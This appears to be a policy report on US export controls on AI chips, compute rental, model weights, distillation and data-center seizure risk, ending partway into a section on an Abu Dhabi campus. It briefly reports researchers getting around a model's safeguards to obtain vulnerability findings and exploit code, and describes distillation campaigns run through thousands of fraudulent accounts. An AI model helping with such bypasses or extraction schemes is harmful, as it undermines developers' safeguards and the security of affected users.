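Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before BIS issued the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

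Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is forty times the value of the sales alleged in the Earthmade case, but it covers all the deals, so it doesn't measure how much was diverted. The same is true of the $2.5 billion of purchases by Company-1 in the Super Micro case.

Sending the chips to China without a license would have been illegal throughout. If Megaspeed kept them in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, the legality of those rentals before November 2026 depends on how one reads the 2023 requirement. Investigators therefore need to find out both where the chips are and who has been using them. Inspecting the racks could establish only the chips' location.

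The government has also had trouble deciding what to do about Megaspeed. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was criticized because his department had not put the company on the Entity List. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a report that the government had wanted to list it. A listing would make it much harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips but would not disable those it already has.

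### How much computing power China rents

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh takes these figures from a Nikkei Asia report and doesn't explain how the institute reached them.

It is hard to compare the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad with the amount inside China. Operators rarely publish rental figures, and the domestic total is hard to count because it includes smuggled chips. Analysts would overstate the importance of rental if they missed many smuggled chips, and understate it if they missed contracts signed through intermediaries.

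The forecast also implies fast growth. A quarter of the total means one unit of computing power abroad for every three at home, and a third means one for every two. The amount abroad would therefore have to grow by half during 2027 if the amount at home stayed the same, and triple if the amount at home doubled. That may have been a reasonable forecast when Chinese companies could rent freely, but the new rule will probably affect it.

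Evidence about particular companies is even weaker. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow exports of these chips to China. Even if DePue is right, the companies could have used smuggled chips, rented ones or both.

### Early responses

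The Vanguard USA reports that the week before the American rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. A regulator could compare the two figures to help find diverted servers, because their chips would seem to use no electricity. The regulator would also need customer records to find out who was renting the other servers.

The United States has given Malaysia and its neighbors a reason to collect such records. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond by restricting imports or putting companies on the Entity List.

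Much of the early reaction from the industry's lawyers concerns costs and uncertainty. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for companies throughout the supply chain. The public comment period ends less than a month before existing operators need their licenses, so BIS has little time to act on objections.

### Whether to permit rental

One argument for permitting rental is that a chip in Johor is easier to monitor than one in Shanghai, and its operator can end the customer's access within minutes. American companies also earn money from selling the chips and sometimes from running the data center. In addition, a Chinese company that can rent legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. National Law Review similarly argues that people have little reason to divert chips if they can lawfully sell computing power to the same customers.

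This case is stronger now that the United States will consider letting Chinese companies buy H200s and install them in China, where BIS can't easily inspect them or take them back. Renting the same chips in Malaysia seems no more dangerous. But Section 744.24 counts only TPP, regardless of chip generation, so 800 rented H200s need a license just as 400 rented B200s do.

Supporters of a ban on rental can reasonably argue that cutting off a customer's access may come too late to stop training. BIS says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. A customer that has rented enough chips for three months may already have the model it wanted, and ending the contract then only prevents it from training the next one. Cutting off access is more useful when the customer is running a model, because the model's users lose the service at once.

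Rental is also harder to monitor than its supporters suggest. The operator knows who signed the contract, but the signer may be an intermediary. The operator can measure how heavily the chips are used without knowing whether the customer is training a chatbot or analyzing military images. To monitor rental properly, BIS would need reliable ownership records and a way to check what customers are doing. Honest customers may object to such checks because they could expose trade secrets.

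A ban might also lead Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its next model, V5, in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Continued rental would help keep them dependent on it, but DeepSeek made its plans while Chinese companies could still rent abroad, so access to American chips doesn't guarantee that companies will keep using them.

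How much a ban would hold China back depends on what happens to the chips its companies can no longer rent. If American or European customers rent them instead, China loses computing power and the data center operators lose little. If smugglers buy them, the United States loses the ability to cut off the chips' users. Nobody has good evidence about how many chips would go to each group.

Licensing seems better than either a complete ban or unrestricted rental, provided that BIS uses it to set conditions. For example, BIS could approve a fixed amount of computing power for running models and require the operator to keep usage records and stop service on request. It should be much more reluctant to approve large training runs, because a customer that has downloaded the finished weights no longer needs the operator.

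## Controlling the export of AI models

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can send the weights of its finished model to China over the internet. An American model could leave the United States the same way. The US government has twice tried to bring models under export law, with a rule on weights in January 2025 and an order to one company in June 2026, but neither is in force in early December 2026.

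### Copying, using and publishing a model

A government can try to control copies of a model's weights, access to the model over a network, or publication of the weights for anyone to download, but all three are harder to stop than a shipment of servers.

A model's weights can be copied as a computer file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each number takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 37 minutes. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so an inspector at a data center can't notice that something is missing, as they can with a chip.

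Most customers use a model on the developer's servers, through a chat page or an API (a connection that lets one program use another), and never receive the weights. A server maker has few buyers and time to check each one before shipping, but an AI developer may have hundreds of millions of users and answers them within seconds. It usually knows a user's email address, payment card and internet address, none of which proves nationality.

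A developer that publishes its model's weights has no customers to check. It doesn't control who downloads the weights or passes them on, and it can't take them back.

The file is of little use without the hardware to run it. Just holding its 2.8 terabytes in memory takes 20 H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, so chip controls also limit what someone can do with a copied model.

### The weight control in the AI Diffusion Rule

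The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. It created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times outsiders' estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. A developer with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 293 days to reach the threshold. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that BIS knew of no model that met the threshold at the time, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

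The Biden administration was worried about chemical and biological weapons, hacking, mass surveillance and human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Sending covered model weights anywhere in the world would have required a license unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for favored destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for the rest, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

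The control also applied to models trained abroad. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, so an Indian company that trained a large enough model in India on H100s would have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil.

BIS exempted published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If a developer anywhere in the world had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that figure would no longer have been controlled. This made sense because there is little point in requiring a license for a model when people can download a stronger one. It also meant that a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing a large enough model.

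Counting operations was a rough way to pick out dangerous models, because better data or methods can produce a stronger model with less computing. For example, a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, could have stayed under the threshold while matching some of the abilities of a model above it.

The rule also did not restrict access to models over a network. A foreign customer could have kept using a covered model through the developer's service, as long as the weights stayed on servers in the United States.

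BIS stated in its November 2026 rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", The Vanguard USA reports. The November rule removed ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for model weights on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block requests that could help a hacker, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers' report reached the government.

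At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict Nvidia's H20. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a license even to release either model to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office.

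Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

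The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality while they were using the models, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick said he was concerned that foreign military intelligence could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't describe the evidence in the letter. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had told it about a narrow bypass only verbally. It objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if the government withdrew models for flaws of this size. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported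 the company in an open letter on 14 June.

Anthropic later tested weaker models on the tasks in the Amazon report. It says three found the same vulnerabilities and all eight it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If so, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied them that particular help. But the company was defending its own product, and its tests covered only the abilities in one report. It had also conceded that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. The government could reasonably have wanted to act before then, given what the underlying model could do without safeguards.

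The scope of the order is harder to defend. Lutnick cited a danger from China, Russia and similar countries, but he also required licenses for Britons, Canadians and Anthropic's own staff. If Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans, a foreign intelligence service could have tried to open an account under a false American identity.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but allowing it first makes sense if the aim was to know who the users were, because Anthropic could name every organization that had Mythos 5 but not every one that had Fable 5.

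Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he told the company that a license was "no longer required". Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and quick warnings about serious bypasses. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

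The license requirement seems to have worked mainly as leverage. The government lifted it once it got changes to the safeguards and a closer view of future models.

### Whether access is an export

The order rested on the idea that a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it over a network. The practical argument for this is that a foreign intelligence service looking for weaknesses in American software gets much the same help from a model on someone else's server as from its own copy. The EAR already treat some disclosures as exports even though no object changes hands, such as when an engineer shows a controlled design to a foreign colleague.

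A customer who uses a model over a network sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that BIS still had its old guidance on its website, which says that remote use of software is not an export. The firm also reads the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks power over remote access.

A second problem is how to classify a model under the EAR, which define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A drawing of a missile part qualifies because a factory needs it to make the part. Lutnick's letter didn't name any item that Fable 5 is required to develop, produce or use. According to Mayer Brown, the word "models" has been in the definition since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed.

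The firm is more sympathetic to the government on the facts. It thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some support to a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence, but says there was no precedent for using this finding to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A ruling could have settled some of this, but the government withdrew the requirement 18 days after imposing it, so the court may have nothing left to decide. BIS largely avoided the question in November by requiring licenses for the chips rather than for access.

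### What the law restricts in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for model weights, and the license requirement for Anthropic's models is no longer in effect. An American developer doesn't need a license to let most foreigners use its models, and probably doesn't need one to send weights to most countries.

The general rules on recipients probably still cover unpublished weights. A developer that emailed a weights file to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a recipient in an embargoed country, or a military-intelligence user would struggle to argue that this was not an export. It is less certain that the rules cover access over a network, for the reasons Mayer Brown gives.

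BIS could also send another letter at any time, because the June settlement did not remove the powers Lutnick cited. Such letters may stay private, so outsiders can't tell whether other developers have received one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary classification for new technologies, to publish the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed permission.

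The government can sometimes influence how a model is released without a legal order. On 26 June OpenAI released a new model, which DW identifies as GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request.

### Theft of weights

Export license requirements influence only people who might apply for a license. A spy who copies a model's weights is already committing serious crimes, and exporting them without a license is one more offense. Preventing theft is therefore mostly the job of the developer's security staff.

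The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the framework most developers refer to in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should usually be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
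| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's researchers thought a company would need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level. Their advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

Developers have since published targets of their own. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections aimed mainly at non-state attackers, and said that the most capable state attackers were outside their scope. One of these protections limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of 10 megabits a second, for example, a thief would need about 26 days to send out a 2.8-terabyte file, which would give the company time to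 notice.

These targets are lower than defending against an adversary like China would require. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company meets them, because describing its defenses in detail would help attackers.

Weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but one recipient was enough to defeat the restriction. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

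The public evidence of Chinese espionage against AI companies mostly concerns secrets other than model weights. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The allegedly stolen files concerned Google's chips and data center software. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access to an earlier Mythos model (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). A developer can cut off unauthorized access to a model, but anyone who copies the weights can use them indefinitely.

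Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on China that same month that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods against American AI firms. He expected the methods to escalate. The first method he described was distillation, which does not require stealing any files.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission, because the competitors acquire abilities for far less than the original developers spent on them. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to the House committee on 12 February 2026. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude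 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic has since alleged much larger campaigns. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes its accusation against Alibaba in the summer. The later figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that attributes campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Dividing each total by the length of the period gives a daily average:

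| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. The higher average in the second may mean that the campaign grew or that Anthropic got better at detecting it.

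The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

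TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations in the spring and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed wrote about them. Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the same companies are widely accused of training their models on other people's work without permission. Distillation also comes from outside China. Google says it has stopped attempts by researchers and companies around the world to extract its Gemini models' abilities.

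Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, so the totals are probably reliable. It is harder for the company to show who sent the requests and what the senders did with the answers. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and the intelligence agencies named many of the same companies, but neither has published enough for outsiders to check them. Both also have an interest in tighter controls.

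It is unknown how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called it "core" rather than merely a supplement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the published figures don't measure its role in China's wider AI sector. The volume looks small, since if Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, or about 0.4 per cent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models in 2025. But the exchanges could be much longer, and a model can learn more from a strong model's worked answers than from the same amount of ordinary web text. Anthropic says it got significant gains from fewer exchanges in its own experiments.

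An export rule can do little about distillation. A distiller takes the model's text output, not the model itself, and under BIS's long-standing advice, using a model remotely is not an export. Even if Congress made remote use an export, Chinese laboratories would still open accounts under false names. BIS can penalize an exporter for an honest mistake, so a strict rule on access would put much of the legal risk on the American companies they deceived.

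The Entity List hasn't solved the problem either. BIS put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on the list in January 2025. Anthropic says that in 2026 Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days in a campaign against one of Anthropic's models.

Sometimes even users don't know which model they are using. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic considers probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage of a single person. A license requirement based on the user's identity would not have prevented this, because Anthropic thought it was serving someone else.

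Developers can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba allegedly moved to a second. Stricter identity checks would help, but Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Chip controls also help, because a company needs computing power to train a model on the answers it has collected.

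### Open weights

Publication is the only one of these routes that is plainly legal. The EAR generally don't apply to published information or software, which is why BIS left open models out of the Diffusion Rule. To control open models, BIS would have to change that exclusion, and an American developer would probably challenge the change as a restriction on free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that export licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, though it later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. The developer would find it harder to make this argument for weights than for source code, because people can't read weights.

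A rule that bound American developers would still leave Chinese developers free to publish their models. On 23 July 2026, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize. In one test, the model had to break through a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed American models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

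The American models were clearly better, although the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face. But a government can't keep automated hacking away from foreign users by restricting American models alone. Moonshot planned to release the full weights by 27 July, and once people have downloaded them, neither the American nor the Chinese government can disable the copies.

Some of America's allies value that permanence. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in June without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski say these customers had no remedy under their contracts. They advise smaller countries to keep open models in reserve in case it happens again. Chinese companies now lead in publishing open models, so each sudden American restriction gives allies another reason to use Chinese models.

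## Judging how likely a government is to seize a data center

Some American allies have more reason to want computing power on their own territory after losing access to Fable 5 in June. But if an American company builds a data center abroad, the host government could take control of it. Analysts can estimate that risk only roughly, by starting with records of past expropriations, in which governments took property from foreign owners, and adjusting up or down for the host's incentives.

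### Five events that people call seizure

It matters which kind of seizure is meant, because each leaves the computing power in different hands:

| Event | Who controls the site afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open nationalization | The host government | Argentina's takeover of the oil company YPF from its Spanish owner in 2012 |
| Gradual takeover through rules or a forced partnership | The host government or a local company it favors | Russia's pressure on foreign companies to sell cheaply after 2022 |
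| Temporary control in a crisis | The host government, at least for a while | The Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 |
| Capture by an invading army | The invader | Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in 2022 |
| Destruction by an enemy | Nobody | Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in 2026 |

Open nationalization is the easiest form of seizure to recognize because the government announces it. Esberg and Perlman (2021), in *Covert Confiscation*, studied less visible methods. In a forced sale, the owner signs a contract under pressure, so the government can claim the terms were fair. A government can also renegotiate a contract to get control, or act outside the law and deny responsibility. It could refuse to supply a data center with more electricity until the owner sold a majority stake to a local partner, or it could demand a share of the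 computing time.

Temporary government control can become permanent. Germany put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a government trustee in April 2022 and nationalized it that November. An invader may capture a site but get little use from it. The last working reactor at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant stopped producing power about six months after Russian troops arrived.

There seems to be no publicly known case of a government seizing a frontier AI data center. Brookings discusses host governments' legal powers and bargaining leverage at length but doesn't cite such a case. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because such sites are few and new. Suppose 20 of them had each operated outside the United States for two years, a total of 40 site-years. If each site had a 2 per cent risk of seizure a year, the chance of no seizures so far would still be about 45 per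 cent. Even at 7 per cent a year, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

### What the expropriation data count

AI data centers have so little history that an estimate has to start from other industries. The standard records cover developing countries. Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations of foreign companies from 1960, Michael Minor continued the count through 1992, and Christopher Hajzler extended it to 2006.

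The datasets on expropriation count "acts", each of which is the taking of any number of foreign companies in one industry, by one country, in one year. Kobrin's first count included 511 acts between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 companies, or about three per act. A government that took one mine and a government that took every foreign bank in the country would each add one act to the total.

The records don't cover rich countries, so they would miss the Dutch case. They count only forced transfers of ownership, so they would also miss a government that let the American owner keep its title but decided who could use the chips. And they don't include the number of foreign companies that kept their property, which is needed to turn a count of acts into an annual risk for one company.

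Insurance records can help estimate how often governments seize foreign investments. *Political Risk Insurance*, by Arel-Bundock, Peinhardt and Pond, covers more than 5,000 contracts that the US Overseas Private Investment Corporation had issued since 1961, along with every claim investors made on them. This lets an analyst compare the losses with the number of insured investments. But host governments may have been more careful with property insured by a US government agency, and investors with nothing to fear had less reason to buy a policy.

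Expropriations were common in the 1970s, became rare in the 1980s, and rose again from the mid-1990s without returning to their 1970s level. An analyst who starts from the 1970s will therefore estimate a much higher likelihood of seizure than one who starts from the 1990s.

The risk of seizure also depends on the industry. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, found that natural resources made up 35 per cent of foreign direct investment in countries that had recently expropriated, against 16 per cent in countries that hadn't. He calls this surprising, since mines and oil fields are the investments most at risk. Duncan (2006), in *Price or politics?*, found that governments tended to expropriate mines during booms in mineral prices. Like a mine, a data center is expensive and hard to move, and a shortage of computing power could have the same effect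 as a mineral boom, making the site more tempting to seize when it is also most valuable to its owner.

The evidence is mixed on whether a data center is safer in a democracy than in an autocracy. Esberg and Perlman found that between 1960 and 2006, governments that faced more political constraints were less likely to nationalize foreign investments openly, but nearly as likely as other governments to use covert methods. *Replication Data for: Covert Confiscation*, which extends the period to 2014, reports the same pattern.

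The risk of seizure also varies among autocracies. Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, studied oil nationalizations and found a lower risk in autocracies with legislatures. According to Esberg and Perlman, that effect depends on whether one leader personally dominates the regime. A legislature probably offers investors little protection in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the two Gulf countries with the largest AI plans. The UAE's Federal National Council is mainly advisory, and the Saudi king appoints every member of the Shura Council.

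### From annual risk to lifetime risk

A small annual risk adds up over the life of a building. If the chance of seizure is *p* each year, the chance of at least one seizure in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The two annual rates below are illustrations, not estimates for any country:

| Annual risk | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
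| 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 18.3 per cent | 33.2 per cent |

Five years is a reasonable period for assessing the risk of seizure for one set of chips, but the building and its power supply may last 20 years. A company that assesses the site only over the life of its first chips will miss most of the risk to the building.

The US government has to consider the combined risk across all sites. If American companies built one data center in each of ten countries, each with a 0.2 per cent annual risk of seizure, the chance of losing at least one within five years would be about 9.5 per cent, assuming the ten governments decide independently. This calculation doesn't apply to ten sites in one country, because a government that seizes one may well take the rest.

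The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is unlikely because both sides' bargaining power changes as the data center is built.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon explained this change, which economists call the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company builds a mine, it can go elsewhere, so the government offers it low taxes and other favors. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the ownership or take the whole mine.

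Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi took majority stakes in their main oil operations without having to send soldiers, and both went on working with the same foreign companies. Saudi Arabia bought 25 per cent of Aramco from its American owners in 1973, raised its stake to 60 per cent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. Abu Dhabi also took 60 per cent of its main oil concessions in 1974, but it let foreign companies keep the other 40 per cent.

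A data center's owner keeps more of its bargaining power than an oil company did. AI chips, unlike oil, become outdated, and the host needs the United States to allow the export of new ones. The site also needs spare parts, software updates and engineers who know the equipment. Esberg and Perlman note that governments may run a seized company badly if its technology is complex. Kobrin himself later found that manufacturers didn't lose bargaining power over time the way mining and oil companies did.

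A government that acted only on self-interest would compare two sums:

Value of controlling the site > future chips and investment lost + repairs and expertise lost + cost of retaliation

A government benefits from seizing a data center if it would gain more than it would lose. The planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows how this balance could shift as a site is built. Its first stage is 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the total. If the government seized the site at that point, it would gain 4 per cent of the planned capacity and probably lose the American chips for the other 96 per cent. Once the campus is complete, the government will have much more to seize and fewer chip deliveries to lose, although it will still need replacement chips.

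This reasoning can fail if leaders misjudge how the United States will respond, or care more about national pride than about computing power. It also fails if the host expects to lose the chips whatever it does.

### Russia's leased aircraft

That is roughly what happened in Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying several hundred aircraft leased from foreign companies. European sanctions gave the owners until 28 March to end the leases. On 10 March the Russian government banned the export of aircraft, and a few days later a new law let airlines register the foreign planes in Russia and keep flying them. AerCap, the world's largest aircraft leasing company, took a charge of about $2.7 billion.

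The aircraft owners had good contracts and undisputed title, but neither helped them get their planes back. Russia took the aircraft simply by banning their export. When the owners sued their insurers in London, the judge ruled in 2025 that they had lost the planes on 10 March 2022, the date of the ban.

Russian airlines kept their Boeing and Airbus planes flying after the manufacturers stopped supplying parts. They took parts from some planes to repair others and bought more through intermediaries. A government that seized AI chips could try the same, so an American refusal to provide repairs might reduce a site's output slowly instead of shutting it down.

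The timing is the most useful part of the precedent. Russia had leased foreign aircraft for years without taking them, and kept them only after sanctions cut off new planes and parts. The prospect of losing supplies can deter a government from seizing equipment, but once the supplier has cut them off, the government has much less to lose.

### Russian control of foreign companies

In 2023 Russia took control of foreign companies' factories and power plants while leaving the companies with legal title. President Putin signed a decree in April that let the state take "temporary" control of assets belonging to owners from countries it considered unfriendly. He immediately applied it to the Russian businesses of two energy companies, Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, and in July to those of Danone and Carlsberg.

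A nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov became head of Danone's Russian business. In March 2024 the Russian government lifted its control of the business, and Danone then sold it at a large discount. Other foreign companies that wanted to leave also had to accept official discounts and pay an exit charge, although many of these sales were formally voluntary.

An American company should watch for a nationalization decree, but also for new limits on selling the site, a compulsory local manager, or a rule against removing equipment. Any of the last three could take away its control of the data center while the land register still lists it as the owner.

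### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law against Nexperia, a Netherlands-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The order let him block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year, while its factories kept working. He said he wanted to stop important technology and production from leaving Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of its shares under a trustee.

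China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, but the court's measures stayed in force.

The Nexperia case shows that even a democracy with independent courts and a strong record of protecting property, such as the Netherlands, can take control of a foreign-owned company if it thinks its security is at stake. An ally that feared suddenly losing American computing power could reason the same way about a data center on its territory. But the case also shows how quickly retaliation can work when a company depends on a plant in its owner's country. A seized data center would similarly depend on American suppliers for new chips.

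### Splitting the estimate in two

Russia's behavior before and after the sanctions suggests estimating the risk in two parts. The first is the chance that relations between the host and the United States break down. The second is the chance that the host then seizes the site. To these the analyst adds a small chance of seizure while relations are still good:

Annual risk = (chance of a breakdown × chance of seizure after one) + (chance of no breakdown × chance of seizure without one)

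Suppose that a host would seize the site in half of all breakdowns, and that the risk without a breakdown is 0.1 per cent a year. The result then depends mostly on how likely a breakdown is:

| Chance of a breakdown each year | Annual risk of seizure | Risk over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.35 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 12.3 per cent |

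These inputs are invented too, but the method makes it easier to see where analysts disagree. Two analysts who disagree about the risk of seizure in Abu Dhabi may agree about what its government would do after a breakdown and disagree only about whether one will happen.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE-US AI Campus is the clearest test because of its size. JLL, a property company, puts Abu Dhabi's existing data center capacity at 374 megawatts, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi data centre leaders unite to meet soaring AI demand* (2026). The campus would have 5 gigawatts, about 13 times as much.

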